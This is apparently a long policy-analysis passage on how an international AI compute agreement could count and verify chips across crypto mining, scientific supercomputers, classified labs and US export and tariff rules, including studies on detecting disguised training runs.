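In February 2021 Nvidia launched the RTX 3060, a graphics card it had tried to make unattractive to cryptocurrency miners without harming other uses. Miners were buying cards that the company wanted to reach gamers. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (2021) explains that the card's software detected features of Ethereum's algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half. According to *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, the card normally reached 40 to 45 MH/s and dropped to between 20 and 25 when it detected mining. A check involving the chip, its firmware and the driver software was meant to stop owners from removing the limit.

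Miners found ways around the limiter, and it did not last.

Nvidia also introduced a separate line of processors only for mining. McDonald estimated from the line's reported sales of $526 million that it supplied about 28 TH/s, around 2% of the network's peak. Miners had a reason to prefer ordinary cards, since they could sell those to gamers afterwards.

The limiter slowed mining on the RTX 3060 only through a set of instructions, and the card still had every circuit that mining required. It was more like a depleted-uranium shield, which an owner can melt and use again, than an end-use form such as coloured glass, whose nuclear material the IAEA treats as practicably irrecoverable. A Bitcoin ASIC is closer to the glass, or even safer, because it never had the circuits for training.

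A limiter against AI training would probably be harder to design than one against Ethereum mining, which used a single published algorithm that hardly varied. Developers constantly change how they train models, and games also use matrix arithmetic. Halving a card's speed would not prevent training, since a determined buyer could use twice as many cards. Parties to an agreement could still welcome such features because they inconvenience evaders, but they should not exempt a card from declaration because it has one.

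### Currencies mined with AI arithmetic

Critics of proof of work have long complained that its guesses have no other value. Several researchers have therefore proposed "useful work", in which the calculation that earns coins also produces something people want. *Coin.AI* (2019) proposed a currency whose miners would each derive a neural network's design from a hash, train the network and have its performance checked. *SEDULity* (2025) also uses model training as its main form of useful work, partly because training already proceeds in rounds that a blockchain network can check in stages.

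A more flexible design appears in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2025), which lets miners choose the matrices they multiply. A miner could use matrices from a model it was already training or running for customers. To stop miners from submitting easy or old calculations, designs of this kind add pseudo-random noise. If the miner wants the product XY, it has to compute

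- (X + E)(Y + F) = XY + XF + EY + EF

where E and F are noise matrices. The miner then subtracts the last three terms to recover XY. If the noise has a simple enough structure, these terms cost little to calculate. The 2025 design's extra cost becomes a negligible share of the total as the matrices grow. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, had once called proof of useful work "probably not feasible".

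Some versions would suit large data centers much better than homes. *SEDULity* warns that a miner who receives matrices over the internet may spend longer downloading them than multiplying them. Two matrices, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, take up 400 megabytes at two bytes per number and take 3.2 seconds to download at one gigabit per second. An H100 at full speed could multiply them in 0.002 seconds. The problem largely disappears if miners use their own matrices, as AI companies could.

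These are research designs, and it is uncertain whether such a currency would attract much hardware. But even one small working currency would undermine an exemption based on use. A company with 10,000 H100s could truthfully declare them as mining equipment while they trained a model, because the same calculation would do both. Inspectors could prove that the chips were earning coins and still not know whether they were also doing restricted work.

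Exempting all "mining ASICs" by name would fail for a similar reason. If a currency rewarded matrix multiplication, the best ASIC for mining it would be an AI accelerator. The exemption would have to describe what the circuits can do, for example by covering chips that compute only a fixed hash function and cannot do general matrix arithmetic.

### What miners should declare

GPUs used for mining should count toward the same reporting threshold as GPUs used for games or rendering, whatever their owner says they are for. A hobbyist with six RTX 3070s has about a quarter of an H100-equivalent and would not have to report anything. If the threshold were 16 H100-equivalents, a mining farm would have to report once it had about 390 of these cards, and a company on the scale of Hut 8 would be far above the threshold.

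Bitcoin ASICs should be exempt from chip declarations, since counting them would add nothing to an estimate of AI computing power. The operator of a large mine could still report its location, the capacity of its grid connection, the type of hardware inside and the names of any tenants who bring their own hardware. Publicly traded miners already publish much of this. Core Scientific, for example, lists its grid capacity by location and power supplier. Private companies usually reveal less.

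A 2025 Texas law requires electricity customers with a load above 75 megawatts at one site to help pay for their grid connection and disclose duplicate applications, among other things. That threshold is too high for an AI agreement, though it may suit grid planning. Core Scientific's Austin site has only 20 megawatts, and the 16 megawatts it leased to CoreWeave there could run about 11,000 GPUs at the 2024 average power per GPU.

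A power threshold could not be set low enough to replace a count of chips. Sixteen H100s and their supporting equipment use roughly 23 kilowatts, less than many supermarkets use. A limit of one megawatt, enough for about 700 GPUs, would miss small clusters. It would also have to apply only to computing sites, since otherwise every steelworks would have to report to inspectors.

Power readings alone would not distinguish a Bitcoin mine from an AI data center, because both can draw a heavy load day and night. Inspectors could also check the records of mining pools, the groups through which miners share earnings, which show how much hashing each miner contributes. Suppose a site declares 100 megawatts of machines that use 25 joules per trillion hashes. They should produce 4 × 10^18 hashes a second. If the site's recorded hash rate is 10% lower, about 10 megawatts are unexplained, enough for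 7,000 GPUs. Old machines or hot weather might account for the gap, and an operator could try to hide it by buying hash rate elsewhere. Inspectors could still ask about the specific gap, as the IAEA does when a country's uranium production does not match its exports and stocks.

Operators should also have to report a change of use, and for ASIC sites the duty should begin when they commit to the conversion. Core Scientific says that transformers, switchgear and cooling equipment can take 12 to 18 months or longer to arrive. Once the building is ready, CoreWeave says it can put new chips into service as little as two weeks after receiving them. A notice filed when the GPUs arrived would therefore lose most of the available warning time. For a farm that already has GPUs, a change-of-use notice would give almost no warning, because the owner could switch from mining to training the same day.

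## Scientific supercomputers

Many scientific supercomputers already contain chips suitable for training AI models, whereas a Bitcoin mine would have to buy them. Alps, at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), runs climate models and physics simulations on the same kind of processor that it uses for AI, and it was used to train a large language model in 2025. An agreement that exempted computers used for science would therefore exempt some large collections of AI accelerators, which their operators could switch to AI training without buying anything.

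### Why science and AI buy the same chips

A weather model divides the atmosphere into millions of cells and repeats the same calculation for each one. GPUs suit this kind of work, so supercomputing centers began buying them well before large language models existed. AI has since become a much bigger market, and the centers buy what manufacturers make for it. Scientists also use AI themselves, and *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss et al., 2021) reported that it made up a growing share of the work at traditional supercomputing centers. Some simulations now have machine learning built in, including two of the GPU workloads profiled in *Minos* (2026).

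Scientific computing differs from AI mainly in the precision it needs. A 64-bit floating-point number holds about 16 significant decimal digits, while a 16-bit number holds about three. In the standard 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 equals 2,048, because the format cannot represent 2,049. A simulation that adds up millions of small changes could lose many of them this way, so much scientific software uses 64 bits. Neural networks tolerate coarse rounding, and their developers have moved from 32 bits to 16 and often to 8.

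High-precision arithmetic takes up a lot of space on a chip because the size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. The table gives the manufacturers' rated speeds for matrix arithmetic.

| Chip | 64-bit rate (TFLOP/s) | Dense 16-bit rate (TFLOP/s) | 16-bit rate ÷ 64-bit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300A | 123 | 981 | 8 |
| Nvidia H100 | 67 | 989 | 15 |
| Nvidia B200 | 37 | 2,250 | 61 |
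| Nvidia B300 | 1.3 | 2,250 | About 1,700 |

Nvidia has removed nearly all the 64-bit hardware from the B300, which it sells for AI. AMD designed the MI300A for supercomputers and kept much more 64-bit hardware in it. But the MI300A is almost exactly as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so a chip built for science can also be a full AI accelerator.

### Language models trained on Alps and Frontier

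The largest part of Alps has 10,752 GH200 chips, each combining a CPU with an H100-generation GPU. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) gives this part's 64-bit speed as about 434 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Its rated 16-bit speed is about 25 times that, or about 10,750 H100-equivalents.

CSCS and two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, used Alps to train Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. According to the model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), it learned from 15 trillion tokens and took about 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly seven times the 10^24 FLOP at which one draft treaty would prohibit training. Coles and colleagues measured 723 tokens per second per GPU on 4,096 GPUs:

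- 723 × 4,096 ≈ 2.96 million tokens per second
- 15 × 10^12 ÷ (2.96 × 10^6) ≈ 5.1 million seconds, or 59 days

With interruptions and other overheads, a realistic estimate is about 90 days. At the measured speed, the run would have passed 10^24 FLOP after nine days.

The main run used about 6 million GPU-hours, or about 6% of the 94 million that the GH200s on Alps can supply in a year. A center could therefore use more than 90% of its capacity for simulations, accurately describe itself as a scientific facility, and still train a model far above the limit.

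The amount of computing reported for a project also depends on what its owner counts. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes models made by continuing to train the earlier ones. The logged production runs used roughly 2 million GPU-hours, while the project was allocated 9 million. The logged figure leaves out experiments, evaluation and the later stages of training, among other things. An inspector who asked only about the production runs would have learned about less than a quarter of the allocation. If the 70-billion-parameter model trained as fast as its predecessor, its 1.5 million GPU-hours of continued training alone came to about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

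Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has about 37,600 AMD MI250X GPUs, or 14,600 H100-equivalents. In 2023, researchers used it to train FORGE, a family of models for science. The largest had 26 billion parameters and learned from 257 billion tokens:

- 6 × 26 × 10^9 × 257 × 10^9 ≈ 4 × 10^22 FLOP

FORGE's largest run used a twenty-fifth of the 10^24 FLOP limit. It was small more because of the project the researchers chose than because of the hardware. In other tests on Frontier, training reached about 32% of the chips' rated speed. At that rate, the whole machine could do FORGE's largest run in two and a half hours and reach 10^24 FLOP in two and a half days.

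In 2025, Germany opened JUPITER, which has about 24,000 GH200s, and Britain opened Isambard-AI, which has 5,448. That October, the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, which will have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs for both science and AI. If these are as fast as the B200, Solstice will have about 227,000 H100-equivalents, more than 20 times the total for the GH200s on Alps.

### Switching a machine from simulation to training

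CSCS divides Alps into platforms for simulation, weather and climate, and machine learning, but only software separates them. Staff can move a group of chips from one platform to another by changing their labels and reconfiguring them. They did this during the Apertus run, temporarily enlarging the machine-learning platform to meet a deadline. If the government had declared 4,000 chips for AI and 6,000 for science, the declaration could soon have been out of date.

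The first large training run on such a machine is much harder. Coles and colleagues describe software faults that repeatedly crashed the chips' host computers, shared storage that could not deliver data steadily, and network delays that appeared only when thousands of GPUs worked together. Engineers had to fix these problems before the run became stable. Such preparatory work would probably give inspectors some warning at a center that has never trained a large model, but a center with CSCS's experience could start another run with much less warning. A center's experience may therefore matter to inspectors as much as the number of chips it has.

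### Exempting machines limited to high precision

An agreement could exempt a supercomputer if its chips could do only 64-bit arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes limits on precision among the ways to separate AI from other work. Such a limit would let scientists keep the arithmetic they need, while anyone training a model would lose most of the chip's speed.

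They would not lose all of it, because a neural network can also train in 64 bits. An H100 without its lower-precision circuits would still perform up to 67 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Whether that is slow enough depends on the number of chips. Assume that training runs at half the available 64-bit speed:

- A university with 500 such H100s would need about 1.9 years to reach 10^24 FLOP.
- Alps, at half of its 434 × 10^15 FLOP/s, would need about 53 days.

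The real times would be longer, because 64-bit numbers take up four times as much memory as 16-bit ones and take longer to move between chips. But even if Alps took three times as long, it would pass the limit in less than six months. An exemption based on precision would also need a cap on total 64-bit speed, so it would in effect be a threshold.

The restriction would also have to be permanent. A setting in the chip's software would be vulnerable to the same attacks as Nvidia's limiter on Ethereum mining. A manufacturer could physically disable the low-precision circuits instead, but a center that also wanted to use AI for research would then need a second machine.

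Even supercomputers without GPUs can train models. Japan's Fugaku has only general-purpose processors, and in 2024 researchers released a 13-billion-parameter model trained using about 9% of the machine. Training used 380 billion tokens, which implies about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, close to the total for FORGE's largest model. Training is slower and more expensive on such processors, so a declaration threshold can reasonably give them a low weight, but a very large machine should not count as zero.

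### Computing 64-bit results with low-precision circuits

Precision is also becoming a poor guide to what a machine is for, because AI chips can produce 64-bit results without 64-bit hardware. Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues published the method in 2012, and it is now known as the Ozaki scheme. It splits each long number into short pieces, multiplies the pieces exactly and adds the results. People do something similar when they multiply by hand. To find 1,234 × 5,678 with a calculator that accepts only two-digit numbers, split them into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78:

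- 12 × 56 = 672, which stands for 6,720,000
- (12 × 78) + (34 × 56) = 2,840, which stands for 284,000
- 34 × 78 = 2,652
- 6,720,000 + 284,000 + 2,652 = 7,006,652

The Ozaki scheme does this for whole matrices. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits, so it needs eight pieces of seven digits each. Multiplying every piece of one matrix by every piece of the other takes 64 matrix multiplications, but 28 of these affect only digits too small to matter, which leaves 36. A B200 can do about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit whole numbers. Dividing by 36 gives the equivalent of 125 TFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, compared with 37 TFLOP/s from the chip's own 64-bit circuits. The 125 TFLOP/s figure excludes the time spent splitting and recombining the numbers.

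Nvidia added this kind of emulation to its standard mathematics library in 2025. It most helps programs that spend their time multiplying large matrices. Many weather and fluid simulations gain little because they spend more time fetching data from memory.

A laboratory can now have a good scientific reason to buy chips with very little 64-bit hardware, so an inspector could not infer from a hall full of B300s that the owner intended to train models. The emulation scheme also complicates any rule that restricts low-precision arithmetic. Blocking 8-bit operations would stop some simulations along with AI. Permitting them only for 64-bit emulation would require inspectors to know what each multiplication was for, because the circuits do the same work in simulations and AI.

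### Telling AI jobs from simulations

If inspectors cannot tell a machine's purpose from its hardware, they would have to look at how it is used. Supercomputing centers already keep records of who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. The Apertus run would have stood out in these records as a long chain of jobs, each using thousands of GPUs and set up so that only one could run at a time. It also left 63 terabytes of training text in about 2,800 large files.

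Such records are useful if the center is honest. But a government that wanted to hide a training run would control the record keepers and could have them log the run as a climate study. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the usage data cloud companies collect does not cover machines that organisations run for themselves, as most national laboratories do.

Researchers have therefore tried to identify jobs from their effects on the hardware. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) offered records of processor use, memory and temperature for 3,430 labelled jobs. The jobs were common neural networks that researchers had run themselves, so none were disguised. The task was to tell one network from another, rather than to tell neural networks from simulations.

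Three studies also tested disguised training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read built-in GPU counters for quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around one GPU's power cables. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, modelled a meter on the power supply to a whole facility.

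| Measurement | Data | Main result | Result against disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine GPU counters, read once a second | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, 65 of them scientific computing | 98.2% accuracy in separating training from everything else | 43–87% detected when the evader knew how the classifier worked and used a new method |
| Current to one H200, read 10 million times a second | 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | At least 99% detected for three new methods; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
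| Power of a whole facility, read at least twice a second | Simulated power readings only | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | The best method hid 73% of five-minute periods, but 87% of runs were detected within a day |

Rahman and Tajdari's method depends on counters that the operator cannot falsify, which existing chips do not guarantee. It also wrongly flagged about 3% of the 30-second periods in which no training took place. If a center ran 1,000 simulations a day and inspectors judged each on a single period, they would have to investigate about 30 false alarms a day. Watching each job for longer should reduce that number, except for simulations that consistently resemble training.

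An inspector's own probe avoids the problem of false counters, but somebody has to install it and protect it from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single chip, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on other hardware. Their four disguises reduced the evader's training speed by 28% to 69%, which is a substantial deterrent, but all were meant to make training look like inference. At a scientific center, the natural disguise would be a simulation. Rahman and Tajdari did include training that imitated scientific calculations or cryptocurrency mining. Their improved classifier detected the group of disguises containing these 80% to 100% of the time, even when the particular method was new to it. That is encouraging, but their scientific programs were fairly simple, such as calculating the motion of many bodies under gravity, and they did not test a climate model running on thousands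 of chips.

### Why simulations can look like training

A power meter for the whole building would be the easiest to install but would reveal the least about the work inside. Kimpson and colleagues detect training by the rhythm of its power use. The chips calculate together and then exchange results, usually about once a second in their model, and power rises in one phase and falls in the other. They compared training only with inference, which has no steady rhythm, and warn that other programs with a similar cycle would also trigger the detector.

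Many scientific simulations probably repeat a regular cycle of calculation and communication. A weather model calculates the next few minutes of weather in each grid cell, exchanges values between neighbouring regions and repeats. If each cycle takes about a second, a meter that detects AI training by a similar cycle could flag the simulation as training for as long as it runs.

The detector could also miss a real training run. In the scaling tests that Coles and colleagues describe, Apertus processed 16.8 million tokens in each update. At 2.96 million tokens a second, one update takes 5.7 seconds, or 0.18 cycles a second. This is below the range that Kimpson and colleagues searched, which was 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second. Inspectors could search a wider range, but they would pick up more of the other regular activity in the building.

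Average power is even less informative. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) compares the steady load of AI training to that of physical simulations. Servers with eight H100s averaged at most 7.8 kilowatts during training, well below their rated maximum of 10.2, so an inspector could not identify training by looking for machines running at full power either.

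Network traffic may better distinguish training from simulation. In training, all the chips repeatedly combine their parameter changes, whereas in many simulations each chip mainly exchanges data with a few others. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests identifying the largest training runs by this pattern, together with the number of chips and their steady heavy use. But some simulations, including certain models of turbulence, also require every chip to exchange data with many others. Programs that contain both a simulation and a neural network would be harder still to classify, because they belong to both categories.

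Scher and Thiergart think that classifying a state's computing from measurements such as power use would probably be difficult, but more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. Inspectors could then record the measurements each program produces when it runs and compare later measurements with them. Public research centers could often agree to this. A university's climate model may already be open to anyone, and the operator could run it again while inspectors watched.

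Baker and colleagues list several other ways to deal with non-AI work on AI chips. The owner could move it to ordinary processors, or the parties could develop a method for checking that kind of calculation. If the work is not sensitive, inspectors could examine it. An open center like CSCS would therefore mainly need staff time to show that its simulations are genuine, but a weapons laboratory could not show inspectors its code at all.

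### Classified machines

The United States stopped testing nuclear explosives in 1992 and now relies partly on simulations to judge whether its warheads would still work. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, runs many of these simulations. It has 44,544 MI300A chips, equivalent to about 44,200 H100s. At a third of its rated 16-bit speed, roughly the share that the Apertus training run achieved on Alps, El Capitan could perform 10^24 FLOP in 19 hours. An agreement that did not cover classified machines would omit El Capitan, one of the most powerful computers owned by any government.

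The laboratory has good reasons to keep inspectors away from the machine's work. The programs and their results contain information about weapon design, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others make such weapons. Even a list of jobs might show when designers were working on a new problem. Measurements carry risks too, because a probe fast enough to identify a program might also reveal something about what it is calculating. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers recovered the structure and parameters of neural networks from a chip's physical signals.

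The least intrusive option is for a state to declare only where the machine is and how many chips of each type it contains. This would reveal almost nothing new about El Capitan, since the laboratory has published these details. Other governments are less open, and Chinese centers have largely stopped submitting their newest machines to the public ranking of supercomputers.

Such a declaration would help inspectors check that no chips were missing. They could compare it with manufacturers' sales records, and if 60,000 chips had gone to a laboratory that declared 45,000, they could ask about the other 15,000. The laboratory would not have to explain what the chips were doing, so the declaration would not assure other countries that none of the declared chips were training a prohibited model.

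Managed access, which lets the host protect secrets during an inspection, would provide somewhat more. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host to cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off its computers. Those measures work well in a chemical plant, where the computers are incidental, but inspectors visit a supercomputing center to examine the computers, and logging them off would remove most of the evidence.

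Inspectors could still count the racks while the machine was shut down for maintenance, and they could install a slow power meter outside the secure area. Baker and colleagues suggest following IAEA practice by having inspectors read the instruments' records on site, under the owner's supervision. The owner could also open a random sample of the instruments to check for hidden functions.

Inspectors would need something to compare the meter's readings with. US laboratories publish test programs that resemble their real workloads, including the CORAL-2 collection, which *Minos* used in profiling GPU workloads. A laboratory could run some of these while inspectors recorded the power, then argue that its classified simulations produced the same pattern. This would be weaker than inspecting the real code, since a state could design a training run to imitate the published program, but it would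 let inspectors investigate an alarm without seeing anything secret.

Checking what goes into the building would help less. The text used to train Apertus took up 63 terabytes, which fits on a few large drives, and a weapons laboratory already brings in drives for its own work. The finished model, at about 140 gigabytes, would fit on a memory stick.

Nuclear-armed states have accepted little inspection of this kind. The American version of the Additional Protocol lets the United States exclude activities of direct national security significance. The draft by Scher and colleagues would cover sensitive sites but allow more automated monitoring there and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that unequal treatment could undermine the agreement if other countries considered it unfair. Countries without weapons programs would have reason to consider it unfair,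 because their climate centers would face closer inspection than El Capitan.

A state could reduce the problem by moving its most sensitive work to machines that are poor at AI. Los Alamos National Laboratory already runs weapons simulations on Crossroads, a supercomputer without GPUs. Inspectors could accept much lighter checks on a machine like that, since training a large model on it would take far longer. But the laboratories bought GPUs to make many simulations faster and cheaper, and would want something in return for giving them up. If a state kept its GPUs and refused any check on their use, the other parties would have to plan as though all of them were available for training.

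## US rules that separate AI chips from other chips

The United States already separates AI chips from other processors to control exports and collect a tariff. Most of the rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports. These rules limit who may receive certain chips abroad, but don't restrict how many an American company may own at home. A plan to make companies report their largest clusters ended in 2025. In December 2026, Congress was close to passing a bill on tracking exported chips.

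### Total processing performance and performance density

The US export control list describes AI chips in an entry numbered 3A090. BIS gave the entry its present structure in October 2023, through the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

- TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Manufacturers count this as two operations, so the speed on the data sheet is 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. The exporter must use the dense rate, at whichever precision gives the highest result.

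- H100: 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832
- RTX 4090: 330.3 × 16 ≈ 5,285

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the same figure for the H100. At 8-bit precision, both chips do twice as many operations on numbers half as long as 16-bit ones, so their TPP stays the same. A manufacturer therefore can't change a chip's TPP by advertising a different precision.

The US formula doesn't account for how many bits a chip uses for the running total, so it counts the RTX 4090 as a third of an H100, rather than a sixth as in the earlier table of gaming cards. An AI agreement that copied this formula would roughly double how much Nvidia's gaming cards count.

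Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added it in 2023 to prevent workarounds. Suppose a company cut the H100's design into four smaller chips and sold them together. Each would have a TPP of about 3,958, below the main limit of 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4.

The table combines these measures with the purpose for which the manufacturer designs or markets the chip. Export Compliance Daily reported the limits for the lower bands.

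| TPP | Performance density | Designed or marketed for data centers | Other chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Covered | Covered, but the seller may use a notification procedure |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Covered | Not covered |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Covered, with the notification procedure | Not covered |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Covered, with the notification procedure | Not covered |

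Nvidia soon designed a data-center chip for China, the H20, to fit below these limits. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 put it just outside both of the lower bands. It kept fast memory, which made it useful for running trained models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20 anyway.

### How the 2023 rule caught the RTX 4090

BIS's original rule of October 2022 covered a chip only if it was fast and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more, counting both directions. The RTX 4090 reaches only 64 GB/s through its slot, so Nvidia could sell it freely in China. Nvidia also made versions of its data-center chips with slower links for Chinese buyers. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that BIS responded by removing link speed from the rule. But link speed had also been the clearest difference between gaming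 cards and data-center chips. Without it, the rule treated the RTX 4090 like any other chip with a TPP above 4,800.

The next table applies the 2023 limits to seven Nvidia products, using the company's published specifications.

| Chip | Sold for | TPP | Performance density | Covered by 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Data centers | 15,832 | 19.4 | Yes |
| L4 | Data centers | 1,940 | 6.6 | Yes |
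| RTX 4070 Ti | Gaming | 2,570 | 8.7 | No |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 8.7 | Yes |
| RTX 4090 D | Gaming, in China | 4,707 | 7.7 | No |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,704 | 8.9 | Yes |
| RTX 5090 D | Gaming, in China | 4,750 | 6.3 | No |

The rules covered the RTX 4090 but did not ban every sale of it to China. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes an exception called Notified Advanced Computing for chips that were not for data centers but had a TPP of 4,800 or more. The seller had to notify BIS before shipping, and BIS then had 25 days to decide whether to require a license.

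Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D, which went on sale in China around the start of 2024. It has the same 24 GB of memory as the RTX 4090 but about 11% fewer active processing cores, which puts its TPP 93 points below the limit. Buyers could match the computing power of 1,000 RTX 4090s with 1,123 of the new cards, so the limit made little difference to anyone able to buy in bulk.

The later RTX 5090 D shows that a limit can influence a design more usefully. Nvidia kept all the RTX 5090's graphics cores but cut the rated AI speed by 29%, which made the card noticeably worse for training models with almost no loss for gamers.

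### What a marketing test can do

The L4 and the RTX 4070 Ti use the same chip design, and the gaming card has the higher TPP. 3A090 covers only the L4, because Nvidia sells it for data centers. Its phrase "designed or marketed" therefore lets millions of gaming cards cross borders without paperwork, even though some are faster than products that need a license.

The test is easy to apply because officials can read a manufacturer's brochures and price lists without visiting any customer. A company can hardly sell a product widely for data centers without telling buyers that it is meant for them. Nvidia's license for its gaming-card software also forbids use in data centers, except for blockchain work. Terms like these give a regulator some evidence of how the company intends people to use the card.

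But the test applies to the seller's conduct, and the buyer can still put the card in a server, as the Chinese workshops described earlier do. It also gives the manufacturer some control over how its chips are regulated. If Nvidia stopped advertising the L4 for data centers and sold it in gaming shops, the argument for covering it would have to rest on its design. This would be a bigger problem for an agreement between rival states than it is for BIS, because a government that wanted to evade the agreement could tell its own chipmaker how to market its chips.

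BIS has already reversed the burden of proof for some manufacturers. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required factories and packaging companies to presume that any chip made with an advanced process was a data-center AI chip, unless its designer was on an approved or authorized list or they could rebut the presumption another way. One way was for a trusted company to confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The RTX 4070 Ti has about 36 billion, so a similar gaming chip from an unknown designer would have failed this test.

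Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that in November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption. This makes relabelling harder, but it also burdens designers of harmless chips. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Israeli designers can't qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

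### Allowances for small quantities

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for AI chips almost everywhere. It contained an exception for small orders called Low Processing Performance. Buyers outside China and other arms-embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license:

- 26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,700 H100s
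- 26,900,000 ÷ 5,285 ≈ 5,090 RTX 4090s

The yearly allowance of 1,700 H100s per company was small by an exporter's standards, but it was more than a hundred times the 16-chip limit in one draft treaty. At 50% utilization, that many H100s can perform about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. The allowance renewed every year, so a buyer could have accumulated 8,500 H100s in five years. Someone with ten companies that appeared unrelated could have collected 17,000 in one year. The IAEA's rule on uranium concentrate is stricter in this respect because it adds together most of the stores in a country, whoever owns them.

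Nobody found out how buyers would have used the small-order exception, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS formally withdrew the rule on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and Holland & Knight confirm that the withdrawal also removed the exception.

The November 2026 rule also sets a threshold, but it is based on access to computing power rather than the size of an order. Many Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centers. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that chips are going to a foreign data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies that are based in China or another embargoed country, or whose parent company is. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s exceed the threshold. By the same arithmetic,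 2,271 RTX 4090s would too.

The rule counts together "linked data centers", which share work over physical or digital connections, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading one pool of chips over several buildings. But its wording appears to leave a gap if the operators are unconnected. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten companies without any of them reaching 12 million TPP. Splitting a training run this way would be slow and awkward, but the internet training runs described earlier show that it is possible.

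BIS has also tried limiting exports in proportion to domestic sales. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. One condition caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount sold for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The cap protects American supply, but it is far too high to limit AI development.

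### Tariff exemptions by end use

The US chip tariff depends much more directly on what buyers intend to do. Trump's proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) imposed a 25% duty from 15 January 2026. The duty applies only to chips within narrow bands of TPP and memory bandwidth that fit Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) describes the targets as chips not intended for use in the United States. These were mainly chips that would enter the country for testing and then go on to China.

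The exemptions cover most domestic uses. Particle.news' *U.S. Enacts 25% Semiconductor Tariffs as Critical Minerals Probe Sets Negotiation Clock* (2026) lists American data centers, repairs, research, startups and the public sector, along with consumer and industrial uses outside data centers. The consumer exemption matters little for today's gaming cards. An RTX 5090 has less than half the TPP at which the lower band begins, so the proclamation imposes no duty on it, regardless of use.

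The importer claims the exemption when it declares the goods to customs, and is liable for penalties if the declaration is false. It has a strong reason to claim the exemption, which would save $7,500 on a chip worth $30,000, or $7.5 million on a shipment of 1,000. An importer also can't pay the duty first and reclaim it on re-export, because the proclamation rules out the usual refunds, according to Livingston International's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026).

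The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) pointed out that the proclamation did not explain how one broad exemption, for building up the American technology supply chain, would apply. General customs law would probably govern a later change of use. For some other goods whose duty depends on use, an importer must intend the qualifying use at entry and prove it within three years. This works well for parts that a factory builds into a machine, but would work less well for an H200, which could spend a year in an American data center and then be sold for another use.

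BIS's November 2026 rule explicitly covers changes of use. If a foreign data center starts providing more than 12 million TPP to the restricted companies after its chips arrive, its owner or operator must obtain a license. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that an exporter who ships without a license must warn the recipient of this duty. Data centers that were already providing such access had 90 days to obtain a license or face limits on future supplies.

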